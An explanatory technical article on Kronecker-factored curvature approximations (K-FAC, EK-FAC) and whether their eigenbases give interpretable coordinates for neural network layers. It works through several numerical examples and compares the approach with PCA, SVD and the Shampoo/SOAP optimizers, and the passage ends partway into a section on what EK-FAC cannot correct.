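# Kronecker-factored curvature eigenbases as coordinates for interpreting neural network layers

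## Weights, gradients and the curvature of the loss

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is a method for estimating how a neural network's error responds to changes in its weights. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. For each layer, K-FAC uses two fairly small matrices. One summarizes the signals that enter the layer, and the other summarizes the error signals that arrive back at its output. The eigenvectors of these matrices (the directions that a matrix stretches without turning) together form a coordinate system for the layer's weights. Researchers have since used this coordinate system to shrink networks, to trace a model's outputs back to training examples, and to separate memorized text from more general skills. It is less clear whether the coordinates correspond to parts that the network uses in its computation, or only make its error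 easy to approximate.

### A linear layer and its gradient

Most of a network's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer holds a weight matrix W, with one row per output and one column per input. A vector a of activations, the numbers that earlier layers produced for the current input, enters the layer, and the layer returns s = W a. (Many layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which changes nothing important here.)

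Training adjusts W to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the network predicts badly. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative log-probability the model gave the actual next word. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. At the layer's output, it computes a vector g whose entry g_i is the rate at which the loss changes with s_i.

The weight W_ij contributes W_ij a_j to s_i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is g_i a_j. For all the weights together, the gradient is the outer product g a^T, a matrix of the same shape as W. If a = (2, 0) and g = (1, −3), the weight gradient has rows (2, 0) and (−6, 0). The second column is zero because the second input is zero, and every row is a multiple of a. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, but 8,192 numbers determine its whole gradient at one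 position in a text. K-FAC is efficient because it uses this structure.

### The quadratic approximation

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. To predict what a larger change does, one also needs the rate at which the slope itself changes. Let δ be a change to the weights, written as one long vector. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

ΔL ≈ (gradient)^T δ + ½ δ^T H δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *EigenDamage*, a paper on removing weights from trained networks, start from this formula. Training stops roughly where the gradient vanishes, so they drop the first term and keep ½ δ^T H δ. The terms left out grow with the cube of the change. Deleting a weight outright is not a small change, so in that use the formula is an extrapolation and needs checking against the real loss.

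H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Moving the weights a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h adds ½ h t² to the loss. If h is large, the direction is steep, and a small step makes the predictions much worse. The weights can move along flat directions, where h is near zero, with little effect on the loss. Eigenvalues can also be negative, in which case the loss curves downward along their eigenvectors.

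The entries off the diagonal of H record how weights interact, and ignoring them can mislead badly. Take two weights with

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

A diagonal estimate keeps the two 1s and discards the 0.9s, so it predicts the same increase in loss, ½(1 + 1) = 1, for the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1). The full formula gives ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9 for (1, 1) and ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1 for (1, −1), a nineteenfold difference.

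The problem is the choice of axes. The eigenvectors of this H point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. In coordinates along these directions the matrix is diagonal, so keeping only the diagonal loses no information, and the estimated increases in loss from changes along the two directions add. Wang and colleagues note that weights in real networks are often strongly coupled in this way, and they use other coordinates for that reason.

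Nobody can compute those eigenvectors directly for a large model. The Hessian has one row and one column for each weight, so for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer it has about 2.8 × 10^14 entries. It has to be replaced with an approximation that takes less computation.

### Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

The usual approximations to the Hessian treat the network and the loss as separate functions. Let z be the network's final outputs, such as the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. The chain rule then splits the Hessian into two parts. The first part, called the (generalized) Gauss-Newton matrix, is the average over the data of J^T H_z J, where J holds the derivatives of z with respect to the weights and H_z is the curvature of the loss as a function of z. The second part multiplies the curvature of each output, as a function of the weights, by the residual, which is the gradient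 of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error, the residual is the prediction minus the target.

For losses that are convex in z, as the common ones are, dropping the second part has the practical benefit that the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, even where the Hessian does. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error of the approximation by a quantity proportional to the total size of the residuals. The error is zero if the network fits every training example perfectly.

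The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics. To compute it, one draws a label for each input from the model's own predicted distribution, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, and forms the outer product of the gradient with itself. The Fisher matrix is the average of these outer products over labels and inputs. It describes how fast the model's predicted distribution changes as the weights change. For squared error and for softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss of classifiers and language models, the Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton matrix are identical, because H_z does not depend on the correct label and so averaging over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged.

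The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices therefore agree at any setting of the weights. They also agree with the Hessian if the model fits the data perfectly, as described above, or if its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, since its residuals then average to zero for each input. Wang and colleagues treat the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix as negligible at any local minimum. This claim is looser, because at a minimum the weight gradients cancel on average over the data, but the individual residuals need not be small. A language model cannot fit fresh text perfectly, because the next word is often uncertain, so how close the Fisher matrix comes to the Hessian there depends on how good the model's probabilities are.

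### Whose labels?

It is tempting to skip the sampling and use the labels in the training set. The result goes by the name "empirical Fisher", and Kunstner and colleagues argue at length that it is a poor measure of curvature. (Statisticians often use the same name for the matrix with sampled labels and observed inputs, which has not helped.)

Suppose a two-way classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The gradient at its output score has size 0.01 if the label is the correct one and 0.99 if it is the other. The empirical Fisher uses the training label, which here is the correct one, so the squared gradient is 0.0001. If labels are drawn from the model instead, the average squared gradient is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, which is exactly the second derivative of the loss. The empirical Fisher is therefore 99 times too small, and at a probability of 0.999 it would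 be 999 times too small. Because it shrinks the curvature most where the model is confident and correct, it gives most of its weight to the examples that the model gets wrong.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher near the end of training, as its defenders usually claim, only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its size. A large network that fits its training set almost perfectly violates the second condition. Its gradients on individual examples go to zero, so the empirical Fisher does too, while the Hessian generally does not. In their experiments on small regression and classification problems, the empirical Fisher sometimes worked well, but on one dataset it produced training steps that pointed almost opposite to those from the true Fisher. James Martens had already called the empirical Fisher considerably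 less useful as a curvature matrix in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014).

Sampling labels from the model takes no more compute than using the training labels, since one sampled label per input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. It also removes the need for labelled data, as Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The choice of labels also affects K-FAC, whose gradient covariance S is the average of g g^T. Training labels and sampled labels give different vectors g, and so in general different eigenvectors of S.

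### Why not single weights or neurons?

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have their own reasons to want new coordinates. There is some reason to treat neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, as special in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, but not elsewhere. In the residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output), one could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the weights that read them. This would change the axes entirely but not what the model computes. It would also change the individual weights that read from the residual stream, so their values have little meaning by themselves.

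Even where the axes are special, neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons matching one clean feature seem rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, which means representing more features than a space has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features that are not orthogonal interfere with each other, because when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If each feature appears on few inputs, features are rarely active together, so there is little interference.

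They showed this in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

These were toy networks, and four years later superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each thing separately. But if superposition is common, a method that looks for perpendicular directions in activation space cannot find a separate direction for every feature, because it can return at most one direction per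 dimension and there are more features than dimensions.

### Two simpler rivals: PCA and SVD

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, usually computed after subtracting the mean. K-FAC's activation covariance A, the average of a a^T, is computed without subtracting the mean, so its eigenvectors are uncentred principal components. This makes one half of the K-FAC coordinate system essentially PCA, so any advantage over PCA has to come from the gradients or from the pairing of the two halves.

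PCA does not use the loss. Activations can vary greatly along a direction that has little effect on W's output. Barez and colleagues add that much of the interesting information is context-specific and contributes little to overall variance. In one benchmark they cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. It did better in some tests of locating where a model holds information.

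The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the weight matrix W as a sum of terms σ_k u_k v_k^T, where the vectors u_k are perpendicular to each other, the vectors v_k are too, and σ_k is the strength of each term. The layer reads its input along v_k and writes along u_k, as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains for the attention heads of CLIP, a model of images and text. The SVD is convenient because it needs only the weights. Its main weakness is that, without data, it can't show whether inputs along v_k ever occur. A large σ_k means only that the layer would amplify such inputs if they did.

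Evidence that singular vectors are interpretable is mixed. *Traveling Words* (2023) compared the singular vectors of attention heads with a model's word embeddings and found interpretable patterns in no heads at layer 0, one at layer 5 and most at layer 11. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) trained a mask over a transformer's singular directions to match the original model's predictions, with a penalty for each direction kept. A small subset of directions was enough for tasks such as picking the right pronoun. This is good evidence that a few directions can be sufficient for a task, but weaker evidence that each direction has its own function, because the mask was fitted to the task and some of the directions remained hard to interpret.

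### What to ask of a coordinate system

Arguments about which coordinates are best tend to run together three different properties.

**Near-independent effects on the loss.** Changing several coordinates at once should change the loss by about the sum of the separate effects. In the quadratic approximation, this means the off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix H are close to zero. The eigenvectors of H meet this condition by construction, but the condition does not always determine a unique basis. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two eigenvectors also meets it, and if H were a multiple of the identity, every orthogonal basis would.

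Only a few coordinates should be active on any one input. For a piece u v^T of the weight matrix, a natural measure of activity is the dot product of v with the incoming activations. Average curvature cannot reveal whether this activity is sparse, because an activity of 1 on every input has the same mean square as an activity of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Sparse use also does not guarantee that coordinates affect the loss independently. Features in superposition are each used rarely, but their directions overlap, so changes along them can interact in the loss.

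One test of a direction is whether a person can state its meaning, for example that it responds to French text or to closing brackets. Many useful directions may fail this test. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding network that relies on a chemical structure nobody has yet understood. Barez and colleagues still count such units as concepts. They don't consider a plausible label enough, because they expect that strengthening or suppressing the direction will change the behaviour the label describes.

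## How K-FAC gives a layer new coordinates

K-FAC approximates a layer's Fisher matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. Martens and Grosse (2015) developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* for a training method that multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is impractical to compute directly. The eigenvectors of the Kronecker product also take little computation to find, and they serve as the axes of the layer's new coordinates.

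### Two small factors

The simplest version of K-FAC treats each layer separately by setting to zero every entry of the Fisher matrix that links weights in different layers. These entries matter less for training, which uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix. In a small test network, Martens and Grosse found that the large entries of the inverse lay mostly in the blocks for single layers and for neighbouring layers, but the Fisher matrix itself did not have this structure. Predicting the effect of editing several layers at once relies on the Fisher matrix, not its inverse, so the sum of the loss increases predicted for each layer may not equal the total increase.

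Within a layer, the gradient on one input is g a^T. Written out row by row as a long vector, it is g ⊗ a. Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, in which each entry of the left factor multiplies a full copy of the right factor. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average outer product of this vector with itself:

F = E[(g ⊗ a)(g ⊗ a)^T] = E[g g^T ⊗ a a^T].

The entry that links W_ij to W_kl is E[g_i g_k a_j a_l], where E averages over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's predictions. Everything so far is exact.

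K-FAC then replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

E[g_i g_k a_j a_l] ≈ E[g_i g_k] E[a_j a_l], or F ≈ S ⊗ A,

where S = E[g g^T] is the gradient covariance and A = E[a a^T] is the activation covariance. Martens and Grosse stack the columns of W rather than its rows, which reverses the order of the two factors and changes nothing else. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, note that papers tend to stack columns while code stacks rows. It is one of several reasons they give for why K-FAC is easy to implement wrongly.

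The replacement is exact if the products a_j a_l are uncorrelated with the products g_i g_k. This holds in a deep linear network with squared error, a case that *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) discusses. The backward pass in such a network multiplies by the same matrices for every input, so the gradients are independent of the activations. In an ordinary network, the input determines which neurons are on, which affects both a and g. Martens and Grosse call the replacement a major approximation and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact.

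Storing S and A takes far less memory than storing the full block. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would take up about 1.1 petabytes at four bytes per entry. S and A together have 33.6 million entries and take up 134 megabytes, twice the size of the weight matrix. Their size does not grow with the amount of data used to compute the averages.

### Every pair of eigenvectors

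Let u_i be the eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues λ_i, and let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j. It is easier here to keep a change to the weights as a matrix X of the same shape as W. Multiplying the long vector by S ⊗ A is then the same as computing S X A. If X is the rank-one matrix u_i v_j^T, this gives

S u_i v_j^T A = λ_i μ_j u_i v_j^T.

Every u_i v_j^T is therefore an eigenvector of K-FAC's approximation, with eigenvalue λ_i μ_j. These matrices are perpendicular to each other, because the entrywise dot product of u_i v_j^T and u_k v_l^T is (u_i · u_k)(v_j · v_l), which is zero unless i = k and j = l. There are d_out × d_in of them, as many as the layer has weights, so they form a complete basis, which Wang and colleagues call the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis.

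The eigenvalue μ_j is the mean square of v_j · a, so it measures how strongly inputs tend to lie along v_j. The eigenvalue λ_i is the mean square of u_i · g, which measures how sensitive the loss is to movement of the output along u_i. K-FAC estimates a high curvature for a coordinate if both eigenvalues are large. Merullo and colleagues call the product λ_i μ_j the curvature mass of the pair.

To express the weights in the new coordinates, put the eigenvectors into the columns of two orthogonal matrices U_S and U_A. Then

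C = U_S^T W U_A, and W = U_S C U_A^T.

The coefficient C_ij = u_i^T W v_j is the amount of u_i v_j^T in W, and adding up all the terms C_ij u_i v_j^T restores W exactly. The layer's output is

W a = U_S (C (U_A^T a)).

From right to left, the factors measure the input along each v_j, mix the measurements using C, and write the results along the u_i. The rotated layer computes the same function as the original on every input, including inputs unlike the data used to compute A. The rotation back by U_S comes before any nonlinearity, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. K-FAC's approximations affect the choice of rotation and how much curvature each coordinate appears to have, but they can't introduce error into the rotated layer.

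The new coordinates form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, unlike the list of 4,096 directions in PCA. That makes almost 17 million coordinates, built from 8,192 vectors. The SVD needs only 4,096 terms for the same matrix because its vectors are the ones that make every off-diagonal coefficient zero for W. The eigenvectors of S and A come from the data and the loss, so C need not be diagonal or even sparse.

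All 4,096 coordinates in column j share the input direction v_j, so they are active on exactly the same inputs and to the same degree. Evidence that one of them has a distinct function therefore has to come from the output side or from the size of its coefficient.

### A layer with four weights

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], S = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], W = [[3, 1], [0, 2]].

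The two inputs have equal mean squares and tend to be active together. The eigenvectors of A are v_1 = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. S is already diagonal, so its eigenvectors are the two output axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Multiplying the eigenvalues gives the curvature grid

[[12, 4], [3, 1]],

with one row per output eigenvector and one column per input eigenvector.

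The coefficients are C = W U_A = [[2√2, √2], [√2, −√2]], and their squares are [[8, 2], [2, 2]]. The saliency of a coordinate, the predicted rise in loss if its coefficient goes to zero, is half the squared coefficient times the curvature. The four saliencies are

[[48, 4], [3, 1]],

which sum to 56.

One can check the sum without eigenvectors. Setting all of W to zero changes it by −W, which the quadratic formula predicts will raise the loss by half the trace of S W A W^T. Here W A W^T = [[26, 10], [10, 8]], so the trace is 4 × 26 + 8 = 112 and the predicted increase is 56.

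The saliencies of the original weights do not add up to 56. The diagonal entries of S ⊗ A are 8, 8, 2 and 2, so the weights 3, 1, 0 and 2 have saliencies of 36, 4, 0 and 4, which total 44. The missing 12 comes from the interaction between the two weights in the first row, which multiply inputs that tend to have the same sign. The eigenbasis has no such interaction, and a single component, u_1 v_1^T, accounts for 48 of the 56.

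### How well the approximation fits

By construction, the eigenbasis makes S ⊗ A diagonal. Whether it does the same for the true Fisher matrix depends on the independence assumption.

We can easily invent a layer where the assumption fails. Suppose 80% of the text is prose, for which the activations are v_1 and the gradient is u_1 or −u_1, and 20% is code, for which they are v_2 and u_2 or −u_2. The true curvature is 0.8 along u_1 v_1^T and 0.2 along u_2 v_2^T. It is zero along the mixed pairs, because prose activations never occur with code gradients, or code activations with prose gradients. S and A both have eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, so K-FAC's estimates are 0.64 for the prose pair, 0.04 for the code pair and 0.16 for each mixed pair. K-FAC therefore underestimates the code pair's curvature by a factor of five and ranks it below the mixed pairs, whose true curvature is zero.

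In this example, K-FAC gets the axes right and only the eigenvalues wrong, which eigenvalue correction (EK-FAC) fixes. The axes can also be wrong, because an eigenvector of the true Fisher block is a matrix of the same shape as W that can have any rank, while K-FAC's axes are all rank-one matrices. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) stresses that correcting the eigenvalues doesn't fix this, since the approximation still leaves out interactions between coordinates.

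Martens and Grosse measured K-FAC's error on a network small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix. The network had 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 20 units and 10 outputs, and was partly trained to recognize shrunken images of handwritten digits. They show that the error depends on higher-order cumulants, statistics that vanish if the activations and gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. Summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the error was 2,894, and the upper bound computed from the cumulants was 4,135. These totals don't indicate how large the error is relative to the Fisher matrix itself, but Martens and Grosse's plots show that K-FAC reproduces the matrix's coarse structure. The link to Gaussian statistics is some reason for caution about language models. If each of their features is active on few inputs, as the superposition hypothesis supposes,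 their activations should be far from Gaussian.

Wang and colleagues tested the coordinates more directly. They trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and plotted the Fisher matrix of its second layer in both the original weight coordinates and the eigenbasis. Many weights were strongly correlated in the original coordinates, but in the eigenbasis the correlations were small and the matrix looked close to diagonal. The independence assumption did not guarantee this result.

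This evidence comes from only one layer of one small network, judged by eye. Wang and colleagues also normalized the diagonal entries for the plot, which makes the correlations easy to compare but hides whether K-FAC estimates the curvature along each coordinate correctly. The result supports the first property one might want from a coordinate system, that the coordinates have nearly independent effects on the loss. It doesn't test whether the coordinates are used sparsely or are meaningful.

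### Estimating the factors

To estimate A, one runs the model on a sample of data and averages a a^T. To estimate S, one backpropagates the loss on labels sampled from the model's predictions and averages g g^T. Martens and Grosse found that one extra backward pass with sampled labels gave a good enough estimate for training. Using the training labels instead would produce the empirical Fisher, which has the faults described earlier.

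The weights change during training and old statistics become outdated, so Martens and Grosse use a running average in which each new batch of data counts for at least 5%. For a finished model, a plain average is enough. Merullo and colleagues computed one from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model. They fed the model sequences of 512 tokens and left out the last position of each.

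The amount of data needed depends on which eigenvectors one wants to use. A matrix averaged over n activation vectors has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so a layer with 4,096 inputs needs more than 4,096 tokens before its smallest eigenvalues are informative. Twenty million tokens would give such a layer almost 4,900 per dimension, although tokens from the same passage resemble each other and so count for less than independent samples. For their image models, Merullo and colleagues used one vector from each of 10,000 images, which is 2,000 times fewer than twenty million. The directions with large eigenvalues are probably still reliable there, but those with small eigenvalues are less certain.

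Martens and Grosse handle biases by appending a constant 1 to the activations, which turns the bias into an extra column of W. The matrix A then gains a row and a column that hold the mean activations. Its eigenvectors generally mix the constant with the actual inputs, so a coordinate includes a share of the bias. Leaving the biases out of the decomposition avoids this.

The eigendecompositions are feasible. The number of operations grows as d³ for a d × d matrix, so two factors of size 4,096 take about 2 × 4,096³ operations, times a modest constant. Decomposing the full Fisher block, which has 4,096² rows and columns, would take tens of billions of times more. During training, the decompositions or inversions have to be repeated as the weights change, and they can take up most of the time. Martens and Grosse redid theirs only every 20 steps, with a modest loss of quality. Analysing a finished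 model requires decomposing each factor only once.

### Weights used at many positions

The derivation assumed that each input passes through the layer once. But a language model applies the same W at every token, so the gradient for a whole text is a sum, g_1 a_1^T + g_2 a_2^T + …, with one term per token. The outer product of this sum with itself contains cross terms between different tokens.

Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, met the same problem in image networks, where a convolution layer slides one set of filters across the image. They kept the independence assumption and also assumed that the statistics are the same everywhere in the image and that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. They consider the assumption of uniform statistics fairly harmless, since anyone who uses a convolution assumes something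 similar. They report that the assumption of uncorrelated gradients described their networks quite well, though it sounds more doubtful.

With these assumptions, A becomes an average over image patches and S an average over positions, so each input eigenvector is a pattern over a whole patch. For example, the second convolution layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 48 input maps, 128 output maps and filters of 5 by 5 pixels. A patch therefore holds 1,200 numbers, plus the constant for the bias. The full Fisher block would have about 23.6 billion entries, while A is 1,201 by 1,201 and S is 128 by 128, about 1.5 million entries together.

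Eschenhagen and colleagues extended this to other architectures and distinguished two versions. K-FAC-expand drops the cross terms and treats every token or position as a separate example. K-FAC-reduce averages the activations over positions and sums the gradients before forming the two factors. Take a layer with one weight and two tokens, both with an activation of 1. If both gradients are 1, the total gradient is 2 and its square is 4, but K-FAC-expand sums the separate squares and gets 2. If the gradients are 1 and −1, the total is 0, but K-FAC-expand still gets 2. K-FAC-reduce is correct in both cases because the two activations are the same, but it is generally wrong when they differ.

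Expand suits models that make a prediction at every position, as language models do. Reduce is meant for models that pool all positions into one prediction, such as most image classifiers. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each version is exact in its own setting for deep linear networks with squared error. The proof does not cover even a very simple transformer, because attention mixes information between positions. Eschenhagen and colleagues note that earlier work on transformers used expand without discussing the choice. Merullo and colleagues also average over individual positions, which amounts to expand.

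The choice between expand and reduce made little difference to training speed. A vision transformer reached a target accuracy in about 87,000 steps with expand and 93,000 with reduce, compared with 122,000 for a well-tuned ordinary optimizer. The choice mattered more when Eschenhagen and colleagues used K-FAC to set how strongly to penalize large weights in an image classifier. Reduce took half the time, but without data augmentation its test loss was 0.70, compared with 0.42 for expand. Neither experiment compared eigenvectors. The two versions average different things, so their axes generally differ, even though they train at similar speeds.

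### What the axes depend on

A is computed only from the sampled activations, so a different choice of text gives different axes or curvatures. In the example with four weights, suppose the two inputs tended to have opposite signs, so that A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. The eigenvectors stay the same, but their eigenvalues swap. The saliency of u_1 v_1^T falls from 48 to 16 and the total falls from 56 to 32, though no weight has changed. Flatness therefore depends on the data, and a coordinate with low curvature on web text might have high curvature on computer code.

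S also depends on the loss. If we replaced next-word prediction with, say, the probability of one particular answer, S would change but A would not. With next-word prediction, other things being equal, S mostly reflects the tokens the model is uncertain about, so memorized text that it predicts with near certainty contributes little. In the earlier example of a two-way classifier, the average squared gradient was about 0.01 at 99% confidence, but it would be 0.25 at 50%.

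The dependence on the scale of the activations is more awkward. If the first input of the example layer is multiplied by 10 and the first column of W is divided by 10, the layer computes the same outputs. But A becomes [[200, 10], [10, 2]], and its leading eigenvector moves from 45 degrees to about 3 degrees from the first axis. The total saliency is still 56, but it is divided among different components.

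Martens and Grosse prove that K-FAC's training updates do not depend on this kind of rescaling, as long as damping is negligible. The same is true of any invertible linear change to a layer's activations that the weights compensate for. The update uses S and A only through their inverses, and the effects of the change cancel. This guarantee does not extend to the eigenvectors, which do not transform in the same way unless the change is a rotation, a reflection, or the same scaling of every input.

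Rotating the activations in the residual stream rotates the eigenvectors of A with them and leaves the coefficients C unchanged. The eigenbasis therefore solves the problem of arbitrary rotations that affects single weights and neurons, but it still depends on the arbitrary scales of the activations. In the extreme case, one could rescale the activations along each eigenvector until A was the identity matrix, adjusting W to compensate. The layer would compute the same function, but A would have no preferred directions. The scales in a trained network may carry information because training produced them, but that needs separate evidence, since the function the layer computes does not fix them.

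Equal eigenvalues leave the directions of their eigenvectors undetermined. Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near ties cause a similar problem, because a slightly different sample of text can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. A layer with thousands of eigenvalues is likely to have many that are close together, especially among the small ones. A band of the spectrum, such as the lowest half, can be stable even if the individual directions inside it are not, so near ties affect a method that keeps or removes a whole band less than one that interprets a single direction.

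Ties can also arise between products of eigenvalues. If S and A both have eigenvalues 2 and 1, then u_1 v_2^T and u_2 v_1^T both have a curvature of 2, and their sum, which has rank two, is also an eigenvector of S ⊗ A. The curvature gives no reason to prefer the rank-one components over such mixtures. We get the rank-one components only because we take the eigenvectors of each factor separately.

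### Shampoo and SOAP

Two newer optimizers use almost the same axes for training. One of them, Shampoo, began as an easily computed bound on the full matrix of the Adagrad optimizer, according to *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026). It uses only the gradient matrix of the weights, G. According to *Pro-KLShampoo* (2026), Shampoo's two factors are proportional to the averages of G G^T and G^T G, whereas K-FAC uses gradients at the layer's output and activations at its input.

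For a single example, G = g a^T, so G G^T is g g^T times the squared length of a, and G^T G is a a^T times the squared length of g. Shampoo's factors are therefore versions of S and A that weight some examples more than others. If those lengths were unrelated to the directions of g and a, the eigenvectors would be the same. In practice, G is computed from the training labels and averaged over a batch, which adds cross terms between examples, so the axes should be related but not identical.

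SOAP makes the change of coordinates explicit. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) proved in *SOAP* that one form of Shampoo is equivalent to running Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of the optimizer Adam, in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's factors. They then proposed running Adam itself in that eigenbasis. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) writes out the steps: rotate the gradient G to Q_L^T G Q_R, apply Adam to each entry of the result, and rotate back. Here Q_L and Q_R are the two sets of eigenvectors. The first step has the same form as the formula for C, applied to the gradient instead of the weights. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient along each coordinate, so SOAP measures the scale for each pair of eigenvectors instead of multiplying two eigenvalues. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) treats this as the same idea as the eigenvalue correction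 for K-FAC.

Such optimizers are evidence that these axes are convenient for scaling a gradient. They are weaker evidence about a whole layer's eigenvectors, because SOAP may not use those eigenvectors in practice. In the experiments in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), SOAP divides each side of a weight matrix into blocks of at most 512 coordinates and rotates only within each block. Any side longer than 10,000 coordinates, such as the vocabulary side of the embedding matrix, keeps its original axes.

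## Corrected eigenvalues and their use in influence functions

K-FAC estimates the curvature along a coordinate by multiplying two averages, one over gradients and one over activations. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each pair directly. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* to speed up training. In 2023, researchers used it to compute influence functions for large language models. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text.

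### Measuring each coordinate

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W on one example, a matrix of the same shape as W. In the eigenbasis, its entries are u_i^T G v_j. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and sets the eigenvalue of each coordinate to the mean square of this entry:

Λ_ij = E[(u_i^T G v_j)²].

If the layer processes each input once, then G = g a^T and Λ_ij = E[(u_i · g)² (v_j · a)²]. K-FAC's estimate λ_i μ_j is E[(u_i · g)²] E[(v_j · a)²]. Λ_ij minus this estimate is the covariance of (u_i · g)² and (v_j · a)². K-FAC's estimate is too low if large gradients along u_i tend to coincide with large activations along v_j, and too high if they tend to occur on different inputs.

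The correction requires another pass over the data, because the corrected eigenvalues can only be measured once the eigenvectors are known. It also requires storing one number per weight.

No other diagonal matrix in this basis comes closer to the true Fisher block F, if one measures distance by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). The proof by George and colleagues takes only a few lines. Let U = U_S ⊗ U_A be the rotation into the eigenbasis and D any diagonal matrix. Rotations do not change the Frobenius norm, so

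‖F − U D U^T‖² = ‖U^T F U − D‖² = Σ_k ((U^T F U)_kk − D_kk)² + Σ_{k≠l} ((U^T F U)_kl)².

Only the first sum depends on D, and it is zero when every D_kk equals the diagonal entry (U^T F U)_kk. That entry is the mean squared gradient along coordinate k, which EK-FAC uses as its eigenvalue. K-FAC's products λ_i μ_j are another choice of D, so K-FAC can never be closer to F than EK-FAC is.

### When K-FAC ranks the wrong coordinate first

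Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. On half the data, a = (2, 0) and g = (1, 0). On the other half, a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 2). Then

A = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]] and S = [[0.5, 0], [0, 2]],

and the eigenvectors are the original axes. With one row per output, K-FAC's estimates are

[[1, 0.25], [4, 1]],

while the measured values are

[[2, 0], [0, 2]].

K-FAC assigns its highest curvature to the weight from the first input to the second output. The first input has the larger activations and the second output has the larger gradients, but they never occur on the same example. This weight therefore never receives a gradient, and on this data changing it has no effect on the loss to second order. K-FAC gives the two weights that do receive gradients half their true curvature. The error in K-FAC's estimate has a Frobenius norm of 4.25. The true matrix has a norm of 2.83, so a matrix of zeros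 would be closer to it than K-FAC's estimate, while EK-FAC's estimate is exact.

K-FAC failed for the same reason in the earlier example with prose and code. In both cases, particular inputs matter only to particular outputs. A layer made of specialized parts would behave this way, so K-FAC's eigenvalues are least reliable in the kind of layer that interpretability researchers hope to find.

George and colleagues compared both sets of eigenvalues with the true ones in a small layer of a network that compressed and reconstructed images of digits. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon diverged from the true ones during training, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. Part of this advantage came from fresher data, because they computed the eigenvectors once, at the start, but measured EK-FAC's eigenvalues again at every step. They used training labels, so the "true" matrix was the empirical Fisher. In training,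 EK-FAC lowered the loss more per pass through the data than K-FAC did, though on one image classifier the gain shrank with smaller batches.

### What the correction cannot repair

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's rank-one axes even where the true eigenvectors have a higher rank.

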